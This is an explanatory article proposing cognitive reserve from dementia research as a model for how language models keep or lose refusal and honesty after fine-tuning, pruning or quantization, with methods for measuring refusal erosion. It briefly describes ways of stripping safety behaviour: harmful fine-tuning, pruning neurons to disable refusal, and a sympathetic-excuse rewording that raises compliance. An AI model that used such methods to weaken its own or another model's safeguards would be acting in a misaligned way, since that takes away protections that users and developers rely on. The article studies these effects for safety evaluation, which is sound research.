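# Cognitive reserve as a model of how language models keep or lose safety behaviours under fine-tuning and damage

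## What is cognitive reserve, and why compare a language model with a brain that has it?

In neuroscience, cognitive reserve is the property that lets some people think, remember and manage their lives better than doctors would expect from the damage in their brains. Researchers use the idea mostly to study ageing and dementia. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests and to be honest, but later changes to a model can weaken both behaviours. Rich early training might help a model withstand those changes, much as a long education may help a brain withstand disease.

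### The autopsies behind the idea

Katzman, Terry and colleagues (1988), in *Clinical, pathological, and neurochemical changes in dementia*, examined the brains of 137 residents of a nursing facility, whose average age was 85.5, and compared them with assessments of each person's memory and everyday functioning in life. Of these residents, 78% had dementia and 55% had characteristic Alzheimer's disease. Ten residents had performed in the top fifth of the group, at least as well as the top fifth of those with no brain disease, even though their brains had 80% as many plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's, as the brains of patients with dementia from the disease. These ten also had heavier brains and more large neurons than other residents of their age.

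Katzman and colleagues offered two explanations and did not choose between them. These people might have been in the early stages of the disease and not yet lost large neurons, or they might have started with larger brains and more large neurons, and so "might be said to have had a greater reserve". Blessed and colleagues had already used the word this way twenty years earlier, in 1968. According to the consensus report *Translational research on reserve against neurodegenerative disease*, they described six people with many plaques and almost no sign of dementia, and suggested that the "reserve capacity of the cerebrum" had absorbed the damage.

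How surprising it is that such people stay sharp depends on which kind of damage is counted. *Clinico pathologic studies in dementia* (1988) found numerous plaques in six of nine very old people without dementia, but five of those six had declined on yearly tests, though too mildly for a diagnosis. Plaque counts were poor at distinguishing people with dementia from people without it. Tangles, the twisted protein that builds up inside neurons, were a better guide, since everyone with numerous tangles in the cortex had dementia. People with many plaques and few tangles may therefore stay sharp simply because they have little of the more harmful kind of damage.

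Clinicians now take for granted that a person's symptoms may not match the extent of their disease. *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* (Kobayashi, Hirata and colleagues, 2026) traces how the diagnostic criteria moved from symptoms alone in 1984 to biological markers in 2024. Under the current criteria, a person with no symptoms can have Alzheimer's.

### Cognitive reserve, brain reserve and brain maintenance

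For years researchers used "reserve" and related terms in conflicting ways. The US National Institute on Aging funded a group to clarify the terms, the Collaboratory on Research Definitions for Reserve and Resilience in Cognitive Aging and Dementia. More than 40 specialists contributed to its *Framework for Terms Used in the Research of Reserve and Resilience* (2022), which uses "resilience" as the general term for three concepts. A leaking fuel tank can illustrate all three.

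**Brain reserve** is the amount of neural structure a brain has at a given time, such as its number of neurons or synapses. In one common model, symptoms appear only when this reserve falls below a threshold, so a person who starts with more can lose more before showing symptoms.

**Brain maintenance** is the relative absence of damage or age-related change over time. Here the tank hardly leaks.

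**Cognitive reserve** is a property of the brain that allows better cognitive performance than expected for its degree of damage. The framework leaves the mechanism open, and it could involve molecules, cells or whole networks. The working hypothesis is that reserve helps the brain cope with damage or compensate for it.

By these definitions, Katzman's two explanations describe brain maintenance (escaping the loss of neurons) and brain reserve (starting with more of them), not cognitive reserve. The distinction matters for language models too, because they can keep a behaviour for reasons that differ as much as these.

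The Collaboratory also requires a study of cognitive reserve to include a measure of damage, a measure of cognition, and a third variable, such as education, that might influence the relation between them. It treats moderation as the best evidence, meaning that education changes how much cognition declines with a given amount of damage. The evidence is weaker if educated people merely score higher at every level of damage. Nobody can observe cognitive reserve directly, as *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* points out, so researchers infer it from education, demanding work, bilingualism and similar experiences, which tend to occur together in the same people.

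*A framework for concepts of reserve and resilience in aging* (Stern, 2025) repeats the three definitions almost word for word, but not everyone has adopted them. A 2026 review, *Leisure Activities*, still lists "neural reserve" and "neural compensation" as separate concepts.

### How developers make a language model, and how others alter it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model on very large amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, and it continues harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, as readily as harmless text.

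Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one (preference training), and on tasks where success earns a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Most refusal behaviour comes from this stage. Anyone with access to the finished model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

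Refusal is fairly easy to measure. A tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculates the share with which it complies, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on how the requests are worded. In an NC State announcement, doctoral student Jianwei Li gives the example of a model that will not explain how to steal money but becomes more likely to do so if the user adds that the money will help people. Honesty is harder to measure. Testers can ask questions with known answers and questions the model cannot answer, then count false statements and admissions of ignorance. But a false statement may be a mistake, so testers need some evidence that the model had the right answer available before they call it dishonest.

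People alter finished models for ordinary reasons, and the alterations come in several kinds:

- *Benign fine-tuning* uses harmless data, such as a company's customer-service transcripts. It can weaken refusal even though nobody intended that.
- *Harmful fine-tuning* uses examples of compliance with harmful requests, usually in order to remove refusal.
- *Pruning* removes weights to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. Iofinova (2026) defines it as reducing the number of nonzero parameters, "parameter" being another word for weight. The simplest method sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero.
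- *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits. A weight that took up sixteen binary digits may keep four, which leaves only sixteen possible values for it.

Engineers who prune or quantize language models have mostly tested whether the smaller model retains its knowledge. *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, describes earlier comparisons of compression methods as centred on knowledge tests, and adds safety tests to its own comparison.

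### The analogy as a hypothesis

The comparison pairs the parts as follows.

| In people | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Education and other lifelong experience | Pretraining |
| Damage from ageing, injury or disease | Changes to the weights through fine-tuning, pruning or quantization |
| Preserved memory and reasoning | Preserved refusal and honesty |
| Brain reserve: more neurons and synapses | More weights |
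| Brain maintenance: little damage over time | Weights that move little under a given course of fine-tuning |

The hypothesis, then, is that among models whose weights change by the same amount, those with richer pretraining lose less of their refusal and honesty. The condition of equal change matters because the same fine-tuning can affect two models' weights differently. Suppose two models go through the same thousand steps of fine-tuning and only one still refuses. That model may have tolerated the change, which would be the counterpart of cognitive reserve. Or its weights may have changed less, or in ways that had little to do with refusal, like the brain with many plaques and few tangles.

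Pretraining is an imperfect analogue of education. Schooling exercises the same memory and reasoning that a doctor later tests, whereas models mostly learn refusal in post-training. For the hypothesis to hold, rich pretraining would have to protect a behaviour that the model learns later, which is a stronger claim than the human theory makes about education.

"Richer pretraining" can also mean at least three things, and an experiment on one of them says little about the others.

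It can mean training a model of a given size on more text of the same general kind, perhaps ten times as much, which resembles extra years at the same school.

It can mean the same amount of text, but with more languages and subjects, or with careful writing in place of junk. The human parallel is a broader or better education of the same length. This is closest to what people usually mean when they say that a stimulating life builds reserve.

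It can also mean text about safety itself, such as discussions of why certain requests are dangerous, or dialogues in which an assistant declines them. A developer can add such text without making pretraining longer or, in general, more varied. If this text helps, the natural explanation is that the model learned the behaviour earlier or more thoroughly. Such learning is closer to rehearsing for a test than to having a good education, so the result would be useful to know but would give little support to the idea of a general reserve.

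### Who has made the comparison by name

Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found two papers that apply the term "cognitive reserve" to language models, neither of which is about safety. There may be others in the medical literature, which the searches hardly covered.

The fuller of the two is about bilingualism. Some studies find that people who regularly use two languages develop symptoms of dementia later than people who use only one. Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues (2022), in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. They trained one version further on English Wikipedia and another on the same amount of data from a mixture of English and Greek articles. They picked Greek because its script and grammar are so unlike those of English that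 little would carry over between the two languages. A model's attention weights bring information from earlier words into its prediction of the next. After this training, the researchers damaged both versions by deleting attention weights at random, deleting the smallest ones, or adding random noise.

Before any weights were deleted, the bilingual model was clearly worse at predicting English film reviews. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 76, compared with 36 for the English-only model. As more weights were randomly deleted, the English-only model declined faster and eventually fell behind. The same reversal occurred on some classification tasks after further training. In judging whether a film review was positive, the English-only model's accuracy fell from 91% to 65% when 45% of the weights were deleted, while the bilingual model's fell from 86% to 77%.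 But on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the English-only model stayed ahead at every level of damage.

Daras and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why variety might help, for a much simpler system. In it, several tasks share one small internal representation, and each task has its own set of weights that reads an answer off it. If noise of variance σ² strikes the shared part, the average error over T tasks is

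error with noise = error without noise + R(T) · σ²

where R(T) is the squared size of the read-out weights, averaged over the tasks. A toy case shows what happens to R. Squeeze two unrelated tasks into a representation with a single dimension, and the best read-out weight for each is 1/√2, so R is 1/2. Add a third unrelated task and R falls to 1/3. Noise now does less harm per task. The price is a higher error to begin with, since one dimension has to serve three tasks, and the undamaged error rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the added tasks largely repeat the old ones, R does not fall and the benefit disappears.

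The experiment fits the Collaboratory's standard fairly well. Training changed how much a given level of damage reduced performance, which is moderation, and because the amount of text was equal, the result concerns the variety of the text rather than its quantity. The result differs from the human pattern in one respect. People with more reserve tend to perform better before any decline sets in, whereas the bilingual model was more robust to damage but performed worse when intact. Daras and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the brain from artificial networks.

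Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fail*, varied model size instead. They switched off attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, in GPT-2 models of several sizes and looked for the kind of language deterioration that accompanies Alzheimer's. Larger models had to lose a larger share of their heads before they deteriorated to a similar degree. Li and colleagues suggest that attention may offer an analogue of both cognitive and brain reserve. Brain reserve is the closer match because the study varied size, and the result doesn't show what richer pretraining would do for a model of fixed size.

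Other researchers borrow from neurology without making reserve their central idea. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with a particular type of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and finds that the sets for different types overlap heavily. *Mask2Shield* (2026), a defence against attackers who prune neurons to disable refusal, cites a study of how language can reorganise in the right half of the brain after early injury to the left. Nobody appears to have tested, under the name of cognitive reserve, whether richer pretraining protects refusal or honesty in the way that education seems to protect memory. The relevant evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

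## What does reserve predict in people, and how well do the predictions hold?

The most influential theory of cognitive reserve comes from Yaakov Stern, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, who set it out in *Cognitive reserve in ageing and Alzheimer's disease* (2012). The theory makes three predictions that researchers can check separately:

- At equal damage, people with more reserve perform better.
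- Their symptoms begin later.
- Once symptoms begin, they decline faster.

*Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* explains how the last prediction fits with the idea that reserve is protective. Reserve lets damage build up unnoticed, so a person with high reserve is already at an advanced stage of the disease when the first symptoms appear.

### The rival account: a head start

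Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, argue for a simpler explanation, that education raises the ability a person reaches by early adulthood and that everyone then declines at about the same rate. Doctors diagnose dementia when someone's thinking falls below what daily life requires, so people who start with higher ability reach that point later.

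The two accounts agree on almost everything.

| | Cognitive reserve | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Performance before any damage | Higher | Higher |
| Performance lost for a given amount of damage | Less | The same |
| Start of symptoms | Later | Later |
| Damage at diagnosis | More | More |
| Decline after diagnosis | Faster | Faster, if everyone's decline speeds up with age |

Only the second row, the moderation that the Collaboratory looks for, distinguishes the two accounts. Even Stern's first prediction fits both, and much of the best-known evidence for reserve does not test for this moderation.

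### When symptoms begin

*Influence of education and occupation on the incidence of Alzheimer's disease* (1994) followed 593 people in North Manhattan who were aged 60 or over and free of dementia at the start. Dementia developed in 106 of them, and it was nearly always Alzheimer's disease. People with little education had about twice the risk of the others (relative risk 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.33 to 3.06), and people with both little education and low-level occupations had almost three times the risk. Stern and his co-authors allowed that reserve might delay the symptoms, or that education might make the disease harder for a clinician to detect.

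Later studies mostly agree that less educated people are more likely to develop dementia. Lövdén and colleagues cite a review that pooled 22 reports on new cases and found 1.9 times the risk in this group. But *Cognitive Reserve as a Predictor of Age of Onset and Cognitive Decline* (Marmor, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) found no overall correlation between reserve and age at diagnosis in 642 patients with Alzheimer's at a memory clinic.

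A head start could by itself delay the onset of dementia by several years. According to Lövdén and colleagues, an older person with five extra years of education scores 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, or 3 to 6 IQ points. Memory for events falls by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations per decade between the ages of 60 and 80. At that rate, a lead of 0.3 standard deviations lasts six or seven years. So the later onset of dementia in educated people, which first made the theory popular, would be expected even if education gave no protection against damage.

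### Whether education slows decline

If education protected people as they aged, the gap in test scores between more and less educated people should widen with age. Early studies often reported that it did, but many of them tested people twice and compared those with the same first score, which biases the result. When a more educated person and a less educated person score the same, the more educated one has probably scored below their usual level and the less educated one above theirs. Both tend to score closer to their usual level on the second test, so the less educated seem to decline faster even if nobody's ability has changed.

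Studies that avoid this problem find very little link between education and the rate of cognitive decline. One analysis that Lövdén and colleagues describe combined 14 long-term studies from 12 countries, with 42,170 people. Each extra year of education was associated with slightly less decline in mental speed (0.008 standard deviations per decade), an equally small increase in language decline, and no reliable difference in memory. In a separate meta-analysis, the best estimate for general intelligence implies that a university graduate loses 0.02 standard deviations less than a high-school graduate between 60 and 80, which is about as much as memory ordinarily declines in five months. *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* (Berggren, Nilsson and Lövdén, 2018) applied a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence, to data from a long-running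 Swedish study. The results favoured no effect of education on the decline of memory, knowledge or spatial ability.

The largest study so far, *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging* (Fjell, Rogeberg and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It analysed 407,356 memory scores from 170,795 people over 50 in 33 countries. In the main survey, people heard ten words and repeated as many as they could, immediately and again about five minutes later. People with no education had 0.54 times the odds of recalling a word that people who had finished upper secondary school had, and those with the most education had 1.55 times the odds. The yearly change in these odds hardly differed between the groups.

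Fjell and colleagues also had brain scans of 6,472 people, whom they divided into a more educated and a less educated group. The more educated group started 0.33 standard deviations ahead on memory. Over ten years, its memory declined by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in the less educated group. The decline was almost a quarter smaller, so the effect may not be zero, but the gap between the groups grew by less than a fifth over the decade.

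### Whether reserve softens the effect of damage

The theory could still be right even if memory declines equally fast in more and less educated people. Memory loss depends on how much brain damage occurs and how much memory is lost per unit of damage, so educated people could have suffered more damage and coped with it better. To rule that out, researchers have to measure the brain too.

Nyberg (2021) used 4,422 brain scans and found that the brains of more and less educated people shrank at the same rate. Fjell and colleagues picked out 29 brain regions where shrinkage accompanied memory loss and combined them into a single score, which fell by almost the same amount in both groups (0.68 and 0.74 standard deviations over a decade). People with better brain scores had better memories, and this link was no weaker in the more educated group. Reserve theory predicts a weaker link in that group,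 because educated people's memory should depend less on the state of their brain.

This is the most direct large test of the theory, and it did not show that education weakens the link. However, the estimate is imprecise enough that the link could still be up to about 40% weaker in educated people. The scanned participants also had no cognitive impairment, so the study mostly concerns ordinary ageing, whereas Stern's theory was meant above all to explain Alzheimer's disease.

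In *Cognitive and Brain Reserve as Modifiers of Early Alzheimer Disease–Related Cognitive Vulnerability*, Sewell, Solis-Urra and colleagues (2026) measured blood levels of p-tau217, a form of the tau protein that indicates Alzheimer's, in 621 adults with an average age of 70 and no cognitive impairment. People with more p-tau217 tended to do worse on cognitive tests, and years of education did not change that relationship. A combined measure of social and economic status seemed to weaken the relationship for memory, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests they had run.

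Sewell and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how old each person's brain looked, and compared this with the person's real age. The link between p-tau217 and poor memory, attention and mental speed was weakest in people whose brains looked young for their age. They treat a young-looking brain as a sign of brain reserve. But they saw each person only once, and a brain may instead look young because the disease has not yet harmed it, which would be brain maintenance. Their other measure of brain reserve, based on the size of regions that Alzheimer's typically shrinks, did not affect the link.

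The most favourable recent result comes from families with inherited Alzheimer's disease. The mutations responsible bring on symptoms at a fairly predictable age, so researchers can compare people who are the same number of years from their expected onset. Llibre-Guerra, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Cognitive Reserve on Age at Symptom Onset and Cognitive Decline*, studied 710 members of such families, including 284 who carried a mutation but had no symptoms and 155 who already had symptoms. They measured reserve as the residual, the difference between a person's actual cognitive performance and the performance predicted from demographics and biological markers of disease, rather than using education as a stand-in.

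Among carriers without symptoms, a residual one standard deviation higher was associated with about four times the odds of a perfect clinical rating. Among carriers with symptoms, the same difference in this residual was associated with ratings about 19% less severe at the first visit. Llibre-Guerra and colleagues conclude that reserve delays the disease and slows its progress.

The method makes this result hard to interpret. The residual comes from cognitive tests, and the clinical rating is a judgement of memory, reasoning and everyday functioning. A person who does well on one will tend to do well on the other, whatever the reason. The residual also contains test error and any difference in damage that the biological markers missed.

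### Whether decline is faster once it starts

Several studies of patients have found the faster late decline that Stern predicts. In *Cognitive reserve and its impact on cognitive and functional abilities*, which followed people after a diagnosis of dementia, those with more reserve started with better cognitive function and declined faster, but still had better function after two years. Findings across the literature are mixed, however, and papers summarise them differently. *Statistical Disease Progression Modeling in Alzheimer Disease* describes the link between education and faster decline in new Alzheimer's cases as consistent, whereas *Effect of cognitive reserve on amnestic mild cognitive impairment* cites studies that found faster, slower and similar decline. Lövdén and colleagues counted seven studies of the years before diagnosis. Five found faster decline in more educated people,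 but the largest, with 1,040 participants, found no difference.

Even the positive findings may have little to do with reserve. Lövdén and colleagues point out two ways a higher starting level of cognitive ability alone could produce them.

One possible explanation for faster decline among more educated patients is selection. If a study includes everyone diagnosed with dementia by age 80, a less educated person can qualify after an ordinary decline, but a more educated person, who started with higher cognitive ability, qualifies only after an unusually steep one. Among the patients, more education is then associated with faster decline, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

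The other is timing, because decline speeds up with age. If everyone loses 0.1 × *t*² standard deviations in the *t* decades after turning 50, a person who starts 0.9 standard deviations above the threshold for dementia crosses it at 80, and is then losing 0.6 per decade. A person who starts 1.6 above it crosses at 90, and is then losing 0.8 per decade. Both follow the same curve, but the second is declining a third faster at diagnosis.

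This undermines one way of telling the theories apart. *Midlife occupational cognitive requirements protect cognitive function in old age* reports that people with mentally demanding jobs kept their abilities longer and then declined more sharply. It treats this as evidence for cognitive reserve because brain reserve would predict no difference. But in the example above, a higher starting point alone produces the sharper decline. A slower decline, as in the families with inherited Alzheimer's, would be harder for Stern's theory to explain.

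### What education stands for

Many studies use education because it is easy to record, but people do not receive it at random. Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay at school longer. Lövdén and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.42 between scores at ages 3 to 10 and eventual education. Wealthier parents can also pay for more schooling, as well as better food and healthcare.

Fjell and colleagues found some evidence of this selection. Education was more strongly related to the volume inside the skull, which is settled in childhood, than to the state of the brain regions that matter for memory. Going to university cannot increase that volume, so part of the link must run from early development to education. In the published version, Fjell (2025) adds that the link between education and memory weakened after adjustment for signs of childhood ability and of a bookish home.

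School reforms help to separate the effect of schooling from selection, because they keep whole groups of children in school longer regardless of ability or wealth. In a meta-analysis that Lövdén and colleagues describe, each year of schooling added by such reforms raised later IQ by about two points. *Risk and protective factors of healthy cognitive ageing across diverse global cohorts* (2025) also used a natural experiment, and found an effect of education on cognition six decades later. Schooling therefore seems to raise people's cognitive abilities for decades.

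The effect of schooling on dementia is less clear. One reform extended primary school from six years to seven for 1.3 million people and had no reliable effect on their risk of dementia, though a study of the British reform of 1972, which Fjell mentions, found fewer early diagnoses. Part of the benefit may depend on the work people do later. In a study of more than 7,000 people, those with more education had less dementia, but the link disappeared after adjustment for job complexity.

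### The circularity objection

Another criticism, from Kremen, Elman and colleagues (2022) in *Cognitive Reserve and Related Constructs*, is that researchers use "reserve" to mean both a cause and an effect. They treat it as a cause when they call education or IQ a measure of reserve, and as an effect when they define it as whatever makes people perform better than their damage would predict. If reserve means coping well, then people with reserve cope well by definition, and this is not an empirical finding.

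Kremen and colleagues propose using "reserve" for a person's total cognitive resources at a given time, which IQ tests measure fairly well, and "resilience" for performing better than expected. Separating the two makes it possible to test whether reserve produces resilience. The large studies of ageing suggest that education mostly does not.

Paap (2024), in *Cognitive Reserve?*, would drop the term. Paap argues that the brain determines how well a person thinks, so nobody can perform better than their brain allows, and "better than expected" only means better than scientists can currently explain. For example, if scientists expect performance to depend on grey matter volume and then discover that connections between networks matter too, those connections at first count as reserve because they explain unexpectedly good performance. They stop counting once scientists expect their effect. Paap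 prefers to speak of cognitive capacity, which some influences raise and others lower, in healthy people as well as in patients.

Stern had already accepted the premise in 2002, when he wrote, in a passage that Paap quotes, that the differences "must also have a physiologic basis". The Collaboratory's definition also withstands Paap's example better than Paap allows, because it compares performance with the amount of damage, and finding the network that helps a person cope does not change the number of plaques. Talking about capacity creates its own problem. It puts an influence that raises everyone's score by the same amount in the same category as one that halves the harm done by each lesion, and the evidence needs to separate these two possibilities. Paap's objection is much stronger against the residual method, where each new biological marker can show that some of what was counted as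 reserve is ordinary brain structure.

### How a brain might cope with damage

Barulli and Stern (2013) review three main mechanisms proposed for reserve. The first is efficiency, meaning that a brain that needs less activity for a task can lose more and still perform it. The second is spare capacity, the ability to increase activity further as a task gets harder. The third is compensation, in which the brain uses networks that healthy people do not normally need for the task. Education might contribute to any of these by teaching strategies. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that, if it does, the physical traces would lie in the connections between neurons, which are too fine for ordinary brain scans to show.

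Direct evidence for reserve is scarce. None of the 83 studies of hobbies, exercise and social life covered in *Leisure Activities* measured reserve itself, although some recorded changes in brain connections or growth factors. Brain scans are also ambiguous, because researchers can read low activity as efficiency and extra activity as compensation. A scan supports either idea only if they also show that the person would have performed worse without that efficiency or compensation.

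## How could reserve be measured in a language model?

The Collaboratory requires three measurements in studies of people, and each has a counterpart in a language model. The damage, *D*, could be the number of fine-tuning steps or the amount of noise added to the weights. Performance could be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The candidate source of reserve, *R*, could be the amount or variety of text in pretraining.

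### The regression test

The simplest test fits one equation to results from many models:

outcome = b0 + b1·D + b2·R + b3·D·R

Let *R* be 0 for a model with plain pretraining and 1 for a model with richer pretraining. Then b0 is the refusal rate of the undamaged plain model, and b1, normally negative, is the change in that rate for each unit of damage. The head start, b2, is the richer model's advantage before any damage, and b3 is how much richer pretraining changes the effect of each unit of damage. Reserve theory predicts a positive b3.

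Suppose the plain model refuses 90% of harmful requests with no damage, 80% after one unit of damage and 70% after two. With b2 = 4 and b3 = 0, the richer model refuses 94%, 84% and 74% at the same damage levels. With b2 = 0 and b3 = 5, it refuses 90%, 85% and 80%. Kremen and colleagues use Salthouse's terms for the same two patterns in ageing. A constant gap between groups is "preserved differentiation", and a slower decline in one group is "differential preservation".

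The equation also avoids the circularity that Kremen and colleagues criticise in research on people, because it has separate terms for the cause, pretraining (*R*), and the effect, reserve (b3).

### Refusal erosion

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, an experiment that varies the last stretch of pretraining, define a convenient measure of loss:

refusal erosion = refusal rate before a later training stage − refusal rate after it

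A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards has an erosion of 30 points. If a model with richer pretraining loses only 20 points under the same fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues call the 10-point difference its protection. In the regression, the plain model's erosion at dose *D* is −b1·D and the richer model's is −(b1 + b3)·D, so the protection is b3·D. The richer model's head start cancels out because it is present before and after the damage.

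That cancellation relies on refusal falling in a straight line, but a refusal rate can't keep doing so because it can't fall below zero. A model that refuses 40% of requests can't lose more than 40 points, however fragile it is. Researchers therefore try to start with models that behave alike. Lu and colleagues compared models that were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability before the later training began.

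If researchers test many models and pick a plain one and a richer one with the same score, they risk the bias that Lövdén and colleagues describe in early studies of education, which compared people with the same first score. They can avoid this bias by using one set of requests to choose the models and another to measure their starting point.

Models that perform equally well now can still differ in how easily they forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a test of this on OLMo-2-7B, an openly published model with 7 billion weights. The test compared post-training examples that were already familiar to the model at the end of pretraining with examples that were not, matched so that the finished model predicted both equally well. After further training on chemistry text, the model forgot the familiar examples about a quarter as much as the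 unfamiliar ones. The test used general instruction data, so it provides little evidence about refusal in particular, but its matched comparison would suit a study of reserve.

### Choosing the unit of damage

The number of fine-tuning steps is the easiest measure of dose to obtain, and it corresponds to what a company does to a model. But the same number of steps can change two models' weights by different amounts, so a study that counts only steps cannot distinguish reserve, where a model keeps its safety behaviours despite changes to its weights, from the counterpart of brain maintenance, where the weights change less in the first place.

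The size of the weight change is closer to a count of plaques. Researchers compute the distance between the old and new weights and usually divide it by the size of the old ones. Lu and colleagues measured this in one pair of models and found that training had moved the weights of both by about 0.17%, so neither kept its refusal because its weights had moved less than the other's. This measure ignores the direction of the change, though, and a small change to weights that refusal depends on can do more harm than a large change elsewhere. Adding random noise to the weights partly avoids this problem, because the experimenter sets the size of the noise and it favours no particular direction.

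A dose can also be the change in a model's outputs. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next word. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting better than any measure of change in the weights or in the model's internal activity. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on two larger models. On one dataset, models whose outputs had changed more also forgot more, but on a biomedical dataset, larger changes often went with less forgetting. Each correlation was calculated from only six results.

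Output change is a poor choice of *D* for a test of reserve, even if it predicts forgetting well. A model with reserve keeps much the same outputs when its weights change, so comparing models at equal output change would remove the difference that researchers are looking for. Weight change is the better main dose, with steps and output change reported beside it.

### Lost refusal and lost competence

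Many refusal tests search a response for phrases such as "I cannot". A badly damaged model that produces gibberish uses none of these phrases, so the test counts it as complying even though its output doesn't help with the request.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a more sophisticated test. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One dataset consisted of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Models trained on it often answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these letters as unsafe. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49% after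 this training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such changes to incoherent answers and to unreliable judgements of those answers.

The choice of prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion weights seemed safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. In the smallest model, compliance often rose while harmfulness fell, or the reverse, during training, because a model can answer an unsafe prompt without giving harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the responses, which rises when they become incoherent.

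A study of reserve should therefore sort responses into refusals, coherent compliance and answers that are neither, and should test ordinary skills at every dose. It should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Lu and colleagues included such requests and checked their phrase search against a trained classifier. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of responses.

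Honesty is difficult to measure in a damaged model because damage can erase the facts the model knew. Testers can check whether the model still knows a fact by asking the same question without anything in the prompt that encourages a false answer. They can then count a falsehood as dishonest only if the model answers this plain version correctly. An honest model admits ignorance when it no longer knows the answer, so it should do this more often as damage increases.

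### Margins and the ceiling

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses, but not how strongly it favours refusal over compliance. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Before a model produces a word, it gives every possible next word or word fragment a raw score, called a logit. The margin is the highest score among words that typically open a refusal minus the highest among words that open a compliant answer. A positive margin means that the best refusal opening is more probable than the best compliant one, and a margin of 2 means that it is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable.

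*GradShield* (2026) uses a simpler version, the score for "I" minus the score for "Sure", and found that it began to drop during fine-tuning when the attack success rate began to rise. This measure is crude because a compliant reply can also start with "I", as in "I can help with that". *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) explains that the margin is steadier than either score alone because subtraction cancels out anything that raises or lowers both scores together.

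An invented example shows why margins matter for reserve. Suppose a model's margins across harmful requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Damage *d* lowers every margin by *d*. The model refuses whenever the margin is above zero, so

refusal rate = Φ((μ − d)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The table compares three such models, all with σ = 1. The plain model starts with a mean margin of 2. The head-start model starts at 3 and loses margin at the same rate. The reserve model also starts at 2 but loses half as much margin per unit of damage.

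| Damage *d* | Plain model | Head-start model | Reserve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 69.1% |

Before damage, the plain model would comply with about two of 100 test requests and the head-start model with none, a difference that could easily be chance. After two units of damage, their refusal rates are 34 percentage points apart. The head start existed before the damage, but the test could not detect it because no model can refuse more than 100% of requests.

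This ceiling also affects real tests. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, both models still refused more than 99% of one set of harmful requests after training, so that set was not useful for comparing their erosion. *Why some minds bend, not break*, a study of cognitive reserve in people worried about their memory, had the same problem with participants who scored near the top, and recommends harder tests. For a language model, a harder test would use requests with small margins, such as harmful requests that include a sympathetic excuse.

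The spread of the margins determines how suddenly refusal disappears. If the plain model's mean margin stays at 2 but σ is reduced to 0.25, nearly all requests have similar margins, and refusal collapses from 97.7% at *d* = 1.5 to 2.3% at *d* = 2.5. With σ = 1, the same extra damage reduces refusal from 69% to 31%. Damage lowers each margin by the same amount in both cases, so a collapse does not by itself show that a model has unusually fragile weights.

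### When a head start looks like reserve

Fitting the regression to the refusal rates of the plain and head-start models in the table gives a b3 of about 12 points per unit of damage, because the plain model loses about 28 points per unit and the head-start model about 16. Damage lowers the margins of both models equally in this example, even though the b3 value looks like strong evidence of reserve.

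The probit transformation, which reverses Φ, turns the plain model's refusal rates into 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the head-start model's into 3, 2, 1 and 0. On this scale the two lines are parallel, with b2 equal to 1 and b3 equal to 0, so all the apparent reserve was a head start hidden by the ceiling on refusal rates.

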